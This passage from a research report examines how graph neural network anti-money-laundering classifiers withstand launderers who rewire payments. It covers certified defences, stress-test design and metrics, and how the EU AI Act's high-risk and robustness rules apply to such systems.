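Randomised smoothing can provide such guarantees for almost any model. It makes many random variations of the graph, classifies a payment in each, and takes a majority vote. In a simple version, each copy of the transaction graph keeps the payment under review and deletes every other payment with probability $d$. Suppose the attacker rewires $r$ of those other payments. A copy of the original graph and a copy of the altered graph are identical if all $r$ payments are among those deleted, which has probability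 $d^r$. The attack can therefore change at most a share $1 - d^r$ of the votes. If a share $p$ of the copies of the original graph give an alert, the alert is certain to survive when

$$p - (1 - d^r) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In practice $p$ is an estimate from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. The table assumes that 95% of the copies vote for an alert. The last column shows how many of the other 14 payments in a 15-payment scatter-gather remain in an average copy.

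| Payments deleted | Rewirings covered | Other payments remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 7 |
| 90% | 5 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 59 | 0.14 |

Extending the guarantee to more changes requires deleting more of the graph, and soon almost nothing of the scheme is left. A model that detects the scheme by its shape would then be very unlikely to reach 95% of the votes. This simple guarantee also fails if the launderer redirects the payment under review, because that payment stays in every copy. The AMLWorld attack redirects the illicit payments that the model has to catch.

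Published certificates use more refined mathematics but still cover few changes. On Cora, *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) reports a certified accuracy of 0.49 when an attacker may add or delete up to 15 edges. This means that for 49% of the test papers, the model's prediction is correct and no such attack can change it. Rewiring a payment deletes one edge and adds another, so 15 edge changes allow seven rewirings. Routing a payment through an intermediary deletes one edge and adds two, so the same limit allows five intermediaries, and only if those accounts are already in the graph. Rerouting all 15 payments of a scatter-gather this way would take 45 changes. The limit would cover the two or three transactions added in the Ethereum attacks, but not the thousands of connections that MonTi can add.

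When laundering is rare, certified accuracy is as misleading as ordinary accuracy, because a model that never raises an alert is certifiably right about every legitimate payment. A bank would need certified recall, the share of illicit payments that the model flags and would provably still flag after any change the certificate covers. For scheme recall, it would be enough to guarantee that one payment in each scheme stays flagged.

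Many certificates cover attackers who change a limited number of edges, but a launderer controls accounts. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* describes certificates for attackers who control entire nodes. The method blocks messages at random and calculates the probability that a message from a controlled node reaches the node under review. If it blocks 90% of messages, one from a direct neighbour gets through 10% of the time, and one from two steps away along a single path gets through 1% of the time. Using the network's structure gives stronger guarantees than treating the model as a black box.

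Li (2025) introduces a certified defence called AGNNCert and lists money laundering among the security applications of GNNs. But there seems to be no published test of a certificate on payment data. A useful one would have to deal with repeated payments between the same accounts, new accounts, and changes to amounts and times.

### Combining detectors

Frankart and colleagues suggest an ensemble of several detectors, which helps most if the detectors miss different schemes. If two detectors each catch 60% of schemes and their misses are independent, at least one of them catches 84%. If an attack cuts each detector's rate to 30%, together they catch 51% if their misses are still independent, but only 30% if they miss the same schemes. Two detectors can also raise up to twice as many false alarms as one.

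The evidence on independence is mixed. Attacks rarely transferred between architectures in the Ethereum experiments, but Chen and colleagues' attacks and MonTi's did. An attacker who knows about the ensemble can target all its members at once by trying to lower whichever score is highest. Chen and colleagues' simulated launderer could do this, since it needs only scores.

Adding a model that ignores connections to the ensemble is more obviously appealing, because rewiring cannot affect that model directly. On Elliptic, where Maganti's random forest beat every GNN, the ensemble might lose little accuracy. On AMLWorld, the tree-based XGBoost is much weaker than Multi-GIN, and the attacker can still change the amounts and times that XGBoost uses.

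The limits a test places on the attacker can also affect whether an ensemble looks better than a single model. *FraudBench* (Sheng, 2026) compared neural, tree-based and ensemble models on four public financial datasets. It used attacks with no realistic limits, attacks whose impossible results were filtered out afterwards, and attacks that respected the limits throughout the search. In black-box tests, how the limits were applied could change which model family ranked as most robust. The datasets are tables of fraud and credit-risk cases without payment graphs, but the same problem could easily arise with graphs.

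### Monitoring statistics and customer profiles

Heijmans and colleagues advise banks to combine adversarial training with separate monitoring of graph statistics. However, the cycle counts they used hardly constrained the attack, and they add that an attacker could also include other statistics in the search. Monitors that merge all payments between two accounts also cannot detect a split payment, because splitting changes neither the connection nor the total.

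Secrecy helps more here than in a white-box experiment, because a launderer who sees only a few accounts can't calculate statistics for the whole bank, let alone hold them constant. But one scheme barely affects those statistics, whether or not the launderer tries to hide it. Statistics for each customer, such as how quickly an account passes on the money it receives, are more promising, though they will also flag some innocent customers.

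Rerouting a payment doesn't change the customer's profile, so detectors can still use the profile as evidence. TransXion's profiles include personal details and, for merchants, the type of business. Chen and colleagues want detectors to find "out-of-character" behaviour, meaning payments that look ordinary alone but don't fit the customer. For example, a chain of large transfers may be normal for a wholesaler but strange for a student.

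Adding the profiles raised the GNNs' average precision by at most about 10%, perhaps partly because Chen and colleagues assign each role in a scheme to an account that fits it. Real launderers can do something similar by recruiting suitable accomplices or using front companies. The comparison doesn't measure robustness directly. That would require testing models with and without profiles on schemes before and after the edits.

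### Retraining and forgotten methods

When launderers change their methods, a bank can retrain its model on recent cases, but Deprez, Wei and colleagues describe several difficulties with this in *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems*. Training from scratch on all past data takes a lot of computation, and regulations limit how much data a bank may store and for how long. Training the existing model only on new data can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses its ability to detect older methods. For example, if the share of fan-ins a detector caught fell from 70% to 40% after it was trained on a new type of cycle, launderers could return to fan-ins, and they could keep evading detection by rotating between methods.

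Continual learning tries to prevent this. Replay methods mix some old or artificial examples into the new training data. Other methods reserve parts of the network for particular tasks, or make it costly to change weights that were important for earlier ones. A common form of this last approach minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

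where $F_i$ measures how important weight $i$ was for the earlier tasks and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the model holds on to them. A high $\lambda$ protects old knowledge but slows the learning of new methods.

Deprez and colleagues tested continual learning on two open AML datasets and concluded that it improves adaptability and robustness. They use "robustness" to mean stable results despite small changes in data and settings, which doesn't establish resistance to a deliberate attack. They also warn that experiments can give overly optimistic results if they keep all connections to old data that a bank would no longer have.

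Retraining needs correct labels, which arrive late, if at all. On Elliptic, even retraining with correct labels after every time step didn't restore detection once the dark market had closed. Laundering payments that evade detection can also be labelled licit and poison the next model's training data. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, 2025) presents a defence with a deterministic guarantee against a limited amount of poisoned training data. But most laundering goes undetected, so a bank can't know how many of its labels are wrong or whether the number is within that limit.

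## How to design a stress test for an anti-money-laundering classifier

The published experiments differ so much in their attackers, budgets and measures that a bank could not compare its own model directly with any of them. The bank has to choose all three itself, and it should do so before running any attacks, because each choice can change the result a great deal.

### Defining the attacker and the budget

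The tester first specifies which accounts each simulated launderer controls. These should include only the accounts in the launderer's own scheme, not those of other criminals or of suppliers who receive dirty money in ordinary trade.

The tester then writes down what the launderer knows and wants. If the aim is to hide an entire scheme, the attack should search for changes that remove every alert on it. An attack that only maximizes the number of hidden payments may leave one alert on each scheme, which would make the model look safer than it is.

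For laundering, the most useful unit for the attacker's budget is the number of edits per scheme. A limit of two edits per scheme, for example, stops the attacker from spending a shared budget on a few schemes. The tester should try several budgets to see whether the damage grows steadily or jumps at some point, and record the fees, new accounts and delay each attack would involve for the launderer.

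### Building valid test data

Every edited scheme has to be a series of payments that could actually happen. A simple check is to replay the payments in time order, track each account's balance, and reject any version in which an account spends money it doesn't have. The program should apply this check during the search, because Sheng found that filtering out impossible results afterwards can change which type of model looks most robust.

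After each edit, the program recalculates all the model's inputs from the new list of payments, including account totals and port numbers. It also traces the criminal money again so the labels match the new route.

The program that edits the transaction graph can leave traces that the model detects. For example, if it creates intermediary accounts with no history, the model may flag them for that reason alone and appear robust. The tester can check for this by making the same edits to groups of licit payments. If those groups also start to raise alerts, the model is probably reacting to the missing history rather than to laundering.

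In *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering*, Gosland, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in a dataset they built for the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK supervisor. They added laundering schemes to anonymised bank records and generated synthetic data from the result. They sometimes could not tell whether a pattern came from the schemes, the privacy protection or the interaction of the two. They warn that firms may mistake such artefacts for real signs of risk.

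The tester also has to split the data by time. The model trains on the earliest payments, the bank sets its alert threshold on a middle period, and the attack happens in the last. Every feature must use only what the bank knew at the time, unlike those in the Elliptic data. Labels must follow the same rule, so if investigators confirmed in June that a January payment was laundering, a model trained in March should not have that label. The tester should leave out schemes that span more than one period, or the model will have trained on part of what it is supposed to detect.

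### Attacks of rising strength

A single attack doesn't show whether the model is fragile in general or only against an expert attacker. Running a series of attacks, from simple to expert, with the same budget and permitted edits shows which is true.

| Attack | What the launderer uses | What the result adds |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits | Nothing about the model | The damage from rearrangement alone |
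| Fixed rules | General knowledge of laundering methods | The effect of one known method at a time |
| Search with limited feedback | A few yes-or-no outcomes | The value of learning from failed attempts |
| White-box search | The model's parameters, the graph and the labels | An estimate of the worst case |
| Attack adapted to the defence | All of that and the details of the defence | Whether the defence stops more than the standard search |

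A stress test should start with random edits because, as Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, a random attack needs the least computation and no knowledge of the model or its training data. The random baseline that Heijmans and colleagues used on AMLWorld needs more information, because choosing the most damaging of 50 draws requires the model's scores and the correct labels. That baseline is a fair comparison for a white-box search that selects its result in the same way. To estimate what an uninformed launderer would achieve, the tester should report the average over all the draws.

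Attacks that follow fixed rules, such as adding one intermediary to every transfer, show which laundering methods the model handles badly. They are also the easiest to repeat when the bank updates the model.

In the search with limited feedback, the launderer learns only whether a scheme raised an alert. The number of attempts matters as much as the number of edits. If each new arrangement has a 15% chance of escaping detection and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five escapes is

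$$1 - 0.85^5 \approx 56\%$$

A bank may freeze the accounts involved in a failed laundering attempt, so the test should remove those accounts after each alert. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the simulated launderer lost no accounts and received a detailed score after every edit, so the experiment falls between limited feedback and white-box search.

White-box search is the attack most likely to fail without anyone noticing. It has more information than random edits, so it should do at least as much damage, and with a very large budget it should hide almost all laundering. If either check fails, the search needs to be fixed before its result can be used to judge robustness. A very small gap between the search and random edits is also suspicious, such as the one between the gradient attack and random rewiring against Multi-PNA on Small HI.

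The last attack depends on the defence. If the bank merges accounts with the same owner before scoring, the search must use scores calculated after the merge. If the bank uses two detectors, the search must lower both scores. The tester should also try the edited schemes that fooled the undefended model, since these need no new search.

A bank's response would depend on which tests in this series reduce the model's performance. Large drops under random edits suggest that the model could miss laundering even when nobody is trying to deceive it. If only the white-box search does much damage, the main concern is someone with inside access to the model.

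### Repeated runs and unfamiliar schemes

Two models trained the same way on the same data can have different weaknesses, and two runs of the same search can find different edits. A test therefore needs several trained models and several attacks on each, as in Heijmans and colleagues' experiment on artificial patterns.

A stress test that runs several attacks on several models should record the worst result for each model instead of averaging all the results together. If three white-box searches lower a model's scheme recall by 8, 10 and 15 percentage points, that model's result is 15 points, because a launderer with that much access would use the third search. The tester can then average the worst cases across models and report how widely they vary.

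The test should also include types of scheme that the model has never seen. Östman and colleagues simulated launderers who used three patterns for the first half of a 16-week period and then switched to others. They trained models on the first eight weeks and tested them on an eight-week window that they moved progressively later. Performance fell as the window moved away from the training period, improved when the overlap was around 50%, and then fell again.

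The paper attributes the temporary improvement to the shape of the new patterns, scatter-gather and gather-scatter. Both begin with a fan-out or a fan-in, which the models could recognise, and both involve many more payments than the old patterns. The models lost this advantage when the later parts of the new patterns made up most of the window. Training data can therefore contain much of a scheme type without including that type by name. The tester should check for shared parts and report the result from a test window with no overlap as the main one.

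It also helps to withhold some laundering schemes from the model's developers. The FCA dataset contains familiar methods and harder variations on them, and established detection tools found some much more easily than others, as the project team intended. But Gosland and colleagues warn that firms could tune their systems to the schemes in the dataset without getting better at detecting others. They also note that the dataset can contain only methods that somebody has already identified.

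### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a bank processes a million payments in the test period, of which 1,000 are illicit and belong to 200 schemes. Its investigators can review 2,000 alerts, so the bank flags the 2,000 payments with the highest scores. An attack then rewires some of the illicit payments without adding or removing any, and the bank again flags the 2,000 payments with the highest scores.

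| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit payments flagged | 600 | 420 |
| Payment recall | 60% | 42% |
| Alert precision | 30% | 21% |
| False alarms | 1,400 | 1,580 |
| Schemes with at least one alert | 180 | 170 |
| Scheme recall | 90% | 85% |
| True alerts per detected scheme | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Payment recall and alert precision fall by the same proportion, 30% of their original value, because with 2,000 alerts and 1,000 illicit payments, precision is always half of recall. Reporting both adds no evidence about the model, but they are useful to different people. Developers need a sensitive measure of what the attack changed, which payment recall gives them. Precision matters to investigators, who now have to review 4.8 alerts on average to find an illicit payment, up from 3.3.

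The police and the bank's compliance managers will care more about scheme recall, since a single alert can be enough to start an investigation. The fall from 90% to 85% increases the number of schemes that escape completely by half, from 20 to 30. If the ten additional schemes are large, the bank may miss much of the money, so the test should also report recall by amount.

Scheme recall could have fallen much further. The attack hid 180 payments on balance, and a detected scheme originally had 3.3 true alerts on average. If the launderers had hidden all the alerts on some schemes and left the others alone, 180 hidden payments would have been enough for 54 average schemes. Scheme recall would then have been

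$$\frac{180 - 54}{200} = 63\%$$

with the same payment recall of 42%. A scheme recall of 85% is reassuring only if the attack was trying to hide whole schemes.

Even a detected scheme is harder to prove if it triggers fewer alerts. Suppose investigators recognise each true alert as laundering half of the time, independently of the others. They would uncover 87.5% of schemes with three alerts but only 75% of schemes with two.

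Innocent customers face 180 more false alarms, an increase of 13%. This increase depends partly on the decision to keep the number of alerts at 2,000. Suppose that at the old threshold, the classifier still flags 400 illicit payments after the attack, along with the same 1,400 licit ones. That leaves room for 200 more alerts, so the bank lowers the threshold, which adds 20 illicit payments and 180 licit ones. The test should report results both at the old threshold, which a launderer faces on the first day, and at a fixed number of alerts, which investigators face once the bank has adjusted.

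The total number of false alarms can also hide a change in who is affected. If 400 licit payments newly raise alerts while 220 others no longer do, the total rises by only 180. This can happen even when the attacker changes no licit payments, because rewiring changes the neighbourhoods of innocent accounts. Heijmans and colleagues advise practitioners to check missed laundering and false alarms both with and without an attack. False alarms are best counted per customer, since ten alerts on one shop do a different kind of harm from one alert on each of ten shops.

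PR-AUC covers all thresholds, so it is useful for comparing models before a bank has decided how many alerts it can review. But much of the score may come from thresholds the bank would never use. Östman and colleagues report average precision only where recall is above 60%, because missed laundering is so serious. The hypothetical bank reaches 60% recall only when it reviews as many alerts as it can, so nearly all the thresholds in their measure would produce more alerts than it can review.

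### Setting the pass mark

The bank should write down its pass rule before seeing the results, because someone who chose the rule afterward could make the model pass or fail. The model in the table kept only 70% of its original payment recall, so it fails if the bank requires at least three quarters, but it passes if the bank instead requires a scheme recall of at least 80%.

A minimum detection rate under attack is usually a better pass criterion than a maximum drop in detection, which favours weak models because their detection rate is already low. The bank may also want to limit false alarms, since a model could otherwise pass by flagging more customers than investigators can review.

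The pass mark has to allow for chance. With 200 independent schemes and a scheme recall of 85%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the true recall could be close to the required 80%. Payments in the same scheme tend to be caught or missed together, so treating all 1,000 payments as independent would make the result look too certain. The tester can avoid this by resampling whole schemes. The drop in recall can be measured more precisely than recall before or after the attack, because the same schemes are tested both times.

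A bank can reasonably apply pass marks to the first three attacks and use the white-box results mainly to find weaknesses. Few launderers will have the model's parameters, and a bank that required a pass on the white-box test might accept a model that is worse at detecting ordinary laundering.

### The rest of the bank and the rest of the graph

A launderer has to get past a bank's other controls as well as the GNN. Suppose the invented bank also has fixed rules that catch half of the schemes the GNN misses. Before the attack, the two together detect 190 of the 200 schemes, or 95%. If the rules still catch half of the 30 schemes the GNN misses after the attack, the combined figure falls by 2.5 points, to 92.5%. But the edits might also make the rules less effective. If the rules catch only 6 of the 30, the combined figure falls by 7 points, to 88%, which is more than the 5 points the GNN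 lost on its own. The tester therefore has to run the edited payments through all the controls together and count each scheme only once.

Customer checks and human judgement are harder to simulate. According to *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025), models detect anomalies, investigators work out by hand which accounts belong together, and compliance teams decide what to do. A bank could include this work in the test by giving investigators a mix of alerts from original and edited schemes without telling them which are which. The results would show how often investigators who start from one alert find the scheme's other payments. Scheme recall is calculated on the assumption that they do.

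The test also has to account for each bank seeing only its own part of the payment network. Östman and colleagues' simulator can divide a network among several banks and calculate each bank's features from its own data. Their dataset spreads 100,000 accounts evenly over 12 banks. If a bank sees every payment with one of its own customers at either end, and the accounts in a scheme are spread at random, the share of the scheme's payments that it sees is

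$$1 - \left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^2 \approx 16\%$$

For money that goes from A to B to C, the bank sees both payments if B is its customer, or if A and C both are. The probability of this is

$$\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{11}{12}\times\left(\tfrac{1}{12}\right)^2 \approx 9\%$$

If the bank's graph includes only payments between its own customers, it contains less than 1% of the scheme. Two rounds of message passing are of little use when the second step is missing from the graph.

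Because each bank sees only part of the transaction graph, a launderer can also change a scheme's structure in one bank's graph without changing it in the complete graph. For example, replacing an intermediary with an account at another bank can remove a link from the first bank's graph. A test on the complete graph would miss this change, so the tester should simulate the launderer's actions in the complete graph and then give each model only the payments that its bank would see.

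Sharing information between banks may recover some of the loss. Östman and colleagues tried federated learning, in which banks train a common model without exchanging their customers' data. Most of the models improved slightly as more banks joined, but they still performed much worse than models trained on all the data together. These tests did not include an attack, so it is unknown whether cooperation would also make the models more robust.

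### How banks and supervisors validate models now

Much of this procedure would fit into checks that banks already carry out. In the United States, the main reference is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking agencies. It replaced their general guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on AML systems. The agencies describe tests on data from outside the training sample and from later periods, comparisons of a model's output with real outcomes, and performance thresholds set by the bank. They also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. For a stress test, this would mean that the people who built the model should not design the attacks.

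The guidance isn't binding, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Their definition of a model excludes fixed rules that have no statistical basis, so a bank that followed it closely could validate its GNN without ever testing the GNN and the rules together. Its examples of testing don't include a deliberate attack. The agencies may say more about AI later, since one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI.

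Comparing alerts with real outcomes works badly for laundering because the bank doesn't learn about most of what it misses. In the invented example, 400 of the 998,000 payments without an alert are illicit. A random sample of 1,000 of them would contain 0.4 illicit payments on average, so investigators would usually find none. Waiting for problems to appear doesn't help much either. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026), which models how a compromised AI supplier affects banks, notes that worse ranking of AML alerts causes no immediate loss, but laundering goes undetected for longer. Planted schemes avoid this problem because the tester knows where they all are.

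European supervisors have moved closer to requiring stress tests. In June 2026, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) published draft guidelines on monitoring customers. According to the law firm CMS, in *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026), the draft would have firms regularly stress-test their monitoring and take emerging threats into account. Firms that made major changes to their monitoring methods would also need a documented process for validating them. AMLA published the final guidelines on 2 December 2026 (Abbott Pugh, *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*, 2026). In Britain, Gosland and colleagues list the choice of metrics and validation protocols among the questions still to be settled, so banks do not yet have a common standard against which to compare their results.

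There is a precedent in credit risk for attacking a graph model as part of its validation. *Graph neural networks for credit default prediction*, published in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, tested GraphSAGE and a graph attention network on a graph that connects borrowers with similar finances and personal details. The attacks used gradients to change the borrowers' features, in one step or in many small ones. The attention model kept more of its predictive power than GraphSAGE did, whereas Frankart and colleagues found the opposite on Ethereum with a related attention model. Adversarial training made the models more stable without reducing their performance on unchanged data.

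The approach would need several changes for laundering. An attacker could conceivably change a borrower's recorded income on its own, but a launderer can change features only through payments. The credit graph also depends on borrowers' features, so a realistic test would have to reconnect each borrower to new neighbours after an edit. The study measured performance partly by the area under the ROC curve, which is a poor guide to how many alerts are false. In rule-based AML systems, often 90–98% of alerts are false, according to figures that Östman and colleagues cite. A lender also eventually finds out which borrowers defaulted, so it can check whether its stress test predicted anything.

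## What the EU AI Act requires and whether it covers these classifiers

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires robustness only of high-risk AI systems. A bank's AML classifier is probably not high-risk unless the bank also uses it to assess borrowers. A similar model that the police use to pick out suspects is probably high-risk.

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. Only Annex III could apply to payment monitoring. It lists uses in eight areas, and a use that is not listed is not high-risk, whatever harm it might do. Laundering detection is not listed, though point 5(b), on creditworthiness, and point 6, on law enforcement, come close.

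### Credit scores and the exception for fraud

Point 5(b) covers AI systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (individuals, not companies) or give them a credit score, except systems that detect financial fraud.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe. A laundering detector instead estimates whether activity is likely to be money laundering. The draft therefore puts AML systems outside point 5(b) as long as their intended use doesn't include assessing creditworthiness. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft the same way.

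The provider of a system decides its intended purpose. The provider is whoever develops the system and sells it or puts it to use under their own name, so a bank that builds its own classifier is the provider. Adding a human reviewer does not change how the system is classified under the Act, because the Commission looks only at its intended purpose.

A bank could still bring its classifier within point 5(b) by linking it to lending, for example by sending every customer's laundering score to the model that decides on loans. The Commission would treat the classifier and the loan model as a single high-risk system if their combined output materially influences the decision. If a bank buys a detector for monitoring and later uses it to score borrowers, Article 25 of the Act makes the bank the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

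Even then, Article 15 might not cover laundering detection. According to the draft guidelines, when a credit-scoring system also has other purposes, the compliance assessment should cover only the high-risk purpose. The bank would have to show that its credit scores withstand manipulation, but it would need to consider rerouted payments only to the extent that they change those scores.

Point 5(b) also leaves a gap for customers, because it applies only when a system judges creditworthiness. A false laundering alert can lead to someone losing their bank account, and the Commission counts bank accounts and payment services among the essential private services that the provision protects. Yet a customer who loses an account over a laundering score has less protection under the Act than one who loses it over a credit score. *Combatting financial crime with AI* (Brewczyńska, 2026) attributes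 problems of this kind to poor coordination between the drafters of the AI Act and those of the EU's new AML rules. Brewczyńska thinks the inconsistencies may limit the Act's human rights protections, and that they extend to basic matters such as the definition of an AI system and the terms for human oversight.

### Whether laundering is financial fraud

The Commission says money laundering does not count as financial fraud because other EU legislation already regulates AML work and that work is unrelated to financial fraud. If laundering did count, a bank could use one system for both detecting laundering and lending and still rely on the fraud-detection exception.

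The first reason fits badly with recital 58 of the Act, which describes the exempt systems as ones that Union law provides for, so EU rules on laundering detection would be a reason to exempt it. *Harnessing AI for AML/CFT* (Roussos and Hajduk, 2025) points out that the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation has a provision on the use of AI. The second reason is too sweeping, because fraud is one of the crimes that produce money to launder.

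Better arguments support the same conclusion. Recital 58 concerns fraud "in the offering of financial services", such as a loan application with forged payslips. Someone who launders drug money may not have defrauded anyone. Courts also tend to read exceptions narrowly, and recitals explain a law but are not binding.

For most banks the answer makes no difference, because an exception matters only to a system that the main rule covers:

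| What the system does | If laundering is not financial fraud | If it is |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors payments only | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Mainly detects laundering, but also scores borrowers | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Mainly scores borrowers, but also detects laundering | High-risk | High-risk |

The middle row also treats two detectors differently even though they may be almost identical. Under the draft, a system mainly meant to detect fraud stays outside point 5(b) even if a lender uses its output to assess an applicant. A GNN trained on stolen-card payments could therefore feed a credit model without becoming high-risk, while the same network trained on laundering might become high-risk if used that way.

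The guidelines are not legally binding. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) notes that the consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026, that the text could change before adoption, and that the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the Act.

### Police, financial intelligence units and banks

Point 6 covers several uses of AI by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf. The most relevant is profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes. A GNN that a police force uses to find likely launderers among a set of account owners falls under this entry.

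Banks also help to detect crime, because the law obliges them to monitor payments and report suspicions, but the case for treating this routine monitoring as law enforcement under the Act is weak. The Commission uses the phrase "on behalf of" the authorities for work that a public authority outsources, whereas a bank monitors its customers to meet its own legal duty. The Act's definition of a law enforcement authority includes private bodies only if national law entrusts them with public powers. Although a bank can refuse a payment or close an account, it has no power to search a house or charge a suspect. The case would be stronger if the police asked the bank to run its classifier on particular suspects.

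Banks send their reports to a financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national office that analyses them. Recital 59 excludes FIUs from point 6 when they carry out administrative tasks under EU anti-money-laundering law. In some countries the FIU is part of the police, but the Commission looks at the task rather than the name of the office. Using a model to sort incoming reports by urgency would probably be an administrative task, but the same model could become high-risk if investigators used it to choose suspects in a criminal case.

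A system is high-risk if any of its intended purposes is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, even if most customers use it for something else. This matters to companies that sell blockchain analysis to both exchanges and the police. Such a company could offer the police a separate product, but the two products would have to be truly separable.

Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but never those that profile people. A classifier that scores someone's account from their payments almost certainly profiles that person, so calling its alerts preparatory would not exempt it.

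### When the duties begin

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market or in use before that date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force could therefore keep using an existing classifier for two years and eight months after the duties begin without meeting Article 15, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

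Recital 39 of the Omnibus doesn't define "significant change". Retraining the same network on recent payments seems to leave its design unchanged, while replacing it with a different architecture would probably count as a significant change. Adversarial training is a less clear case, because it changes how the model learns but not how it is built. The rule gives the owner of a fragile model some reason to avoid major improvements.

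### What Article 15 requires

High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Paragraph 4 covers robustness and paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity.

"Robustness" and "cybersecurity" have different meanings in law and in machine learning. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that paragraph 4 concerns unintended causes of failure and paragraph 5 concerns deliberate ones. What researchers call adversarial robustness therefore falls mostly under the Act's cybersecurity requirement. Experiments with rewired payments and added accounts are relevant to paragraph 5. The closure of the dark market in the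 Elliptic data is an example for paragraph 4, because it severely degraded detection although nobody attacked the models.

The AI Act doesn't always separate robustness from cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues note that recital 27 places resistance to manipulation under "technical robustness", wording apparently carried over from the 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds. The EU's Cybersecurity Act counts both accidents and attacks as cyber threats. These differences in definition matter in practice because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can help prove compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act.

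The provider may choose the accuracy measure, and the choice can hide the effect of an attack. Nolte and colleagues explain that researchers usually measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on original and altered data, so a model can look more robust under one measure than another. For the invented bank in the section on stress tests, the attack raises the number of errors on a million payments by 20%, from 1,800 (1,400 false alarms and 400 missed payments) to 2,160, but lowers the share of payments classified correctly only from 99.82% to 99.78%.

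| Measure | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.82% | 99.78% | −0.04 |
| Scheme recall | 90% | 85% | −5 |
| Payment recall | 60% | 42% | −18 |

A provider could truthfully declare an accuracy of 99.8% in both cases, but a buyer could not learn from that figure how much laundering the model misses. The Act's rules on technical documentation also call for accuracy figures for the specific people or groups on whom the system will be used. Those figures could reveal whether a model raises far more false alarms about some customers than others.

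**Consistency.** The Act does not define consistent performance. Nolte and colleagues suggest that it could mean low variance over time in a measure such as accuracy. A rule based on variance would also need a minimum level of performance, because a model whose recall stays at 20% has a standard deviation of zero, while a better model with recall of 70%, 60%, 50% and 60% in four successive quarters has a standard deviation of about 7 points. The rule would also have to allow for chance, because a small bank encounters few schemes in a quarter, so recall can change sharply even if the model is equally good throughout.

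**Errors and faults.** Under paragraph 4, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that come from interaction with people or other systems. In payment monitoring, a file of transfers from another bank might be missing, or a software update might assign payments to the wrong accounts. Providers can meet this requirement with backup systems, such as a set of fixed rules that keeps running when the GNN fails.

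Paragraph 4 also requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning trains on its own biased outputs. For example, two groups of customers might each include ten launderers. The classifier flags six in the first group and three in the second, and investigators confirm them all. The bank labels everyone else licit. In the next round of training, the first group appears to contain twice as many launderers as the second. The new model may then watch the first group even more closely and find still fewer launderers in the second.

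The rule applies to systems that continue to learn after they enter use. A model that a bank retrains every six months and then freezes may or may not be covered. Nolte and colleagues argue that even a frozen model can breach the general requirement in paragraph 1, since a feedback loop can lower its accuracy.

**Attacks.** Paragraph 5 lists threats that technical solutions must address where appropriate. They include data poisoning, model poisoning, confidentiality attacks, and inputs designed to make the model err. Most AML experiments study attacks that use such inputs, known as evasion attacks. The list ends with "model flaws", a term that Nolte and colleagues could not match to anything in the machine-learning literature.

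The Act requires a level of protection that suits the circumstances, the risks, the system's purpose and the state of the art, and it allows some risk to remain. The wording is slightly weaker than in paragraph 4, since systems need only be "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues think this may be because providers have more control over faults in their own systems than over what attackers do.

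The relevant risks are those to health, safety and fundamental rights. AML experiments, however, mostly measure how many illicit payments a model misses. A missed payment helps a criminal but affects people's rights only indirectly, while a false alarm can leave an innocent person without access to their money. A provider who followed Article 15 closely might therefore have to focus more on the false alarms that an attack causes, and the experiments on AMLWorld provide very little information about those.

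### Whether a launderer is an unauthorised third party

Paragraph 5 protects systems from "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. It may not apply to a launderer who reroutes money, because the launderer has an account, a contract with the bank and permission to make each payment, and has not broken into a computer.

Whether a customer counts as authorised depends on what the authorisation is for. Customers have permission to supply data to the system, because every payment they make goes through the monitoring, but none has permission to manipulate the system's output.

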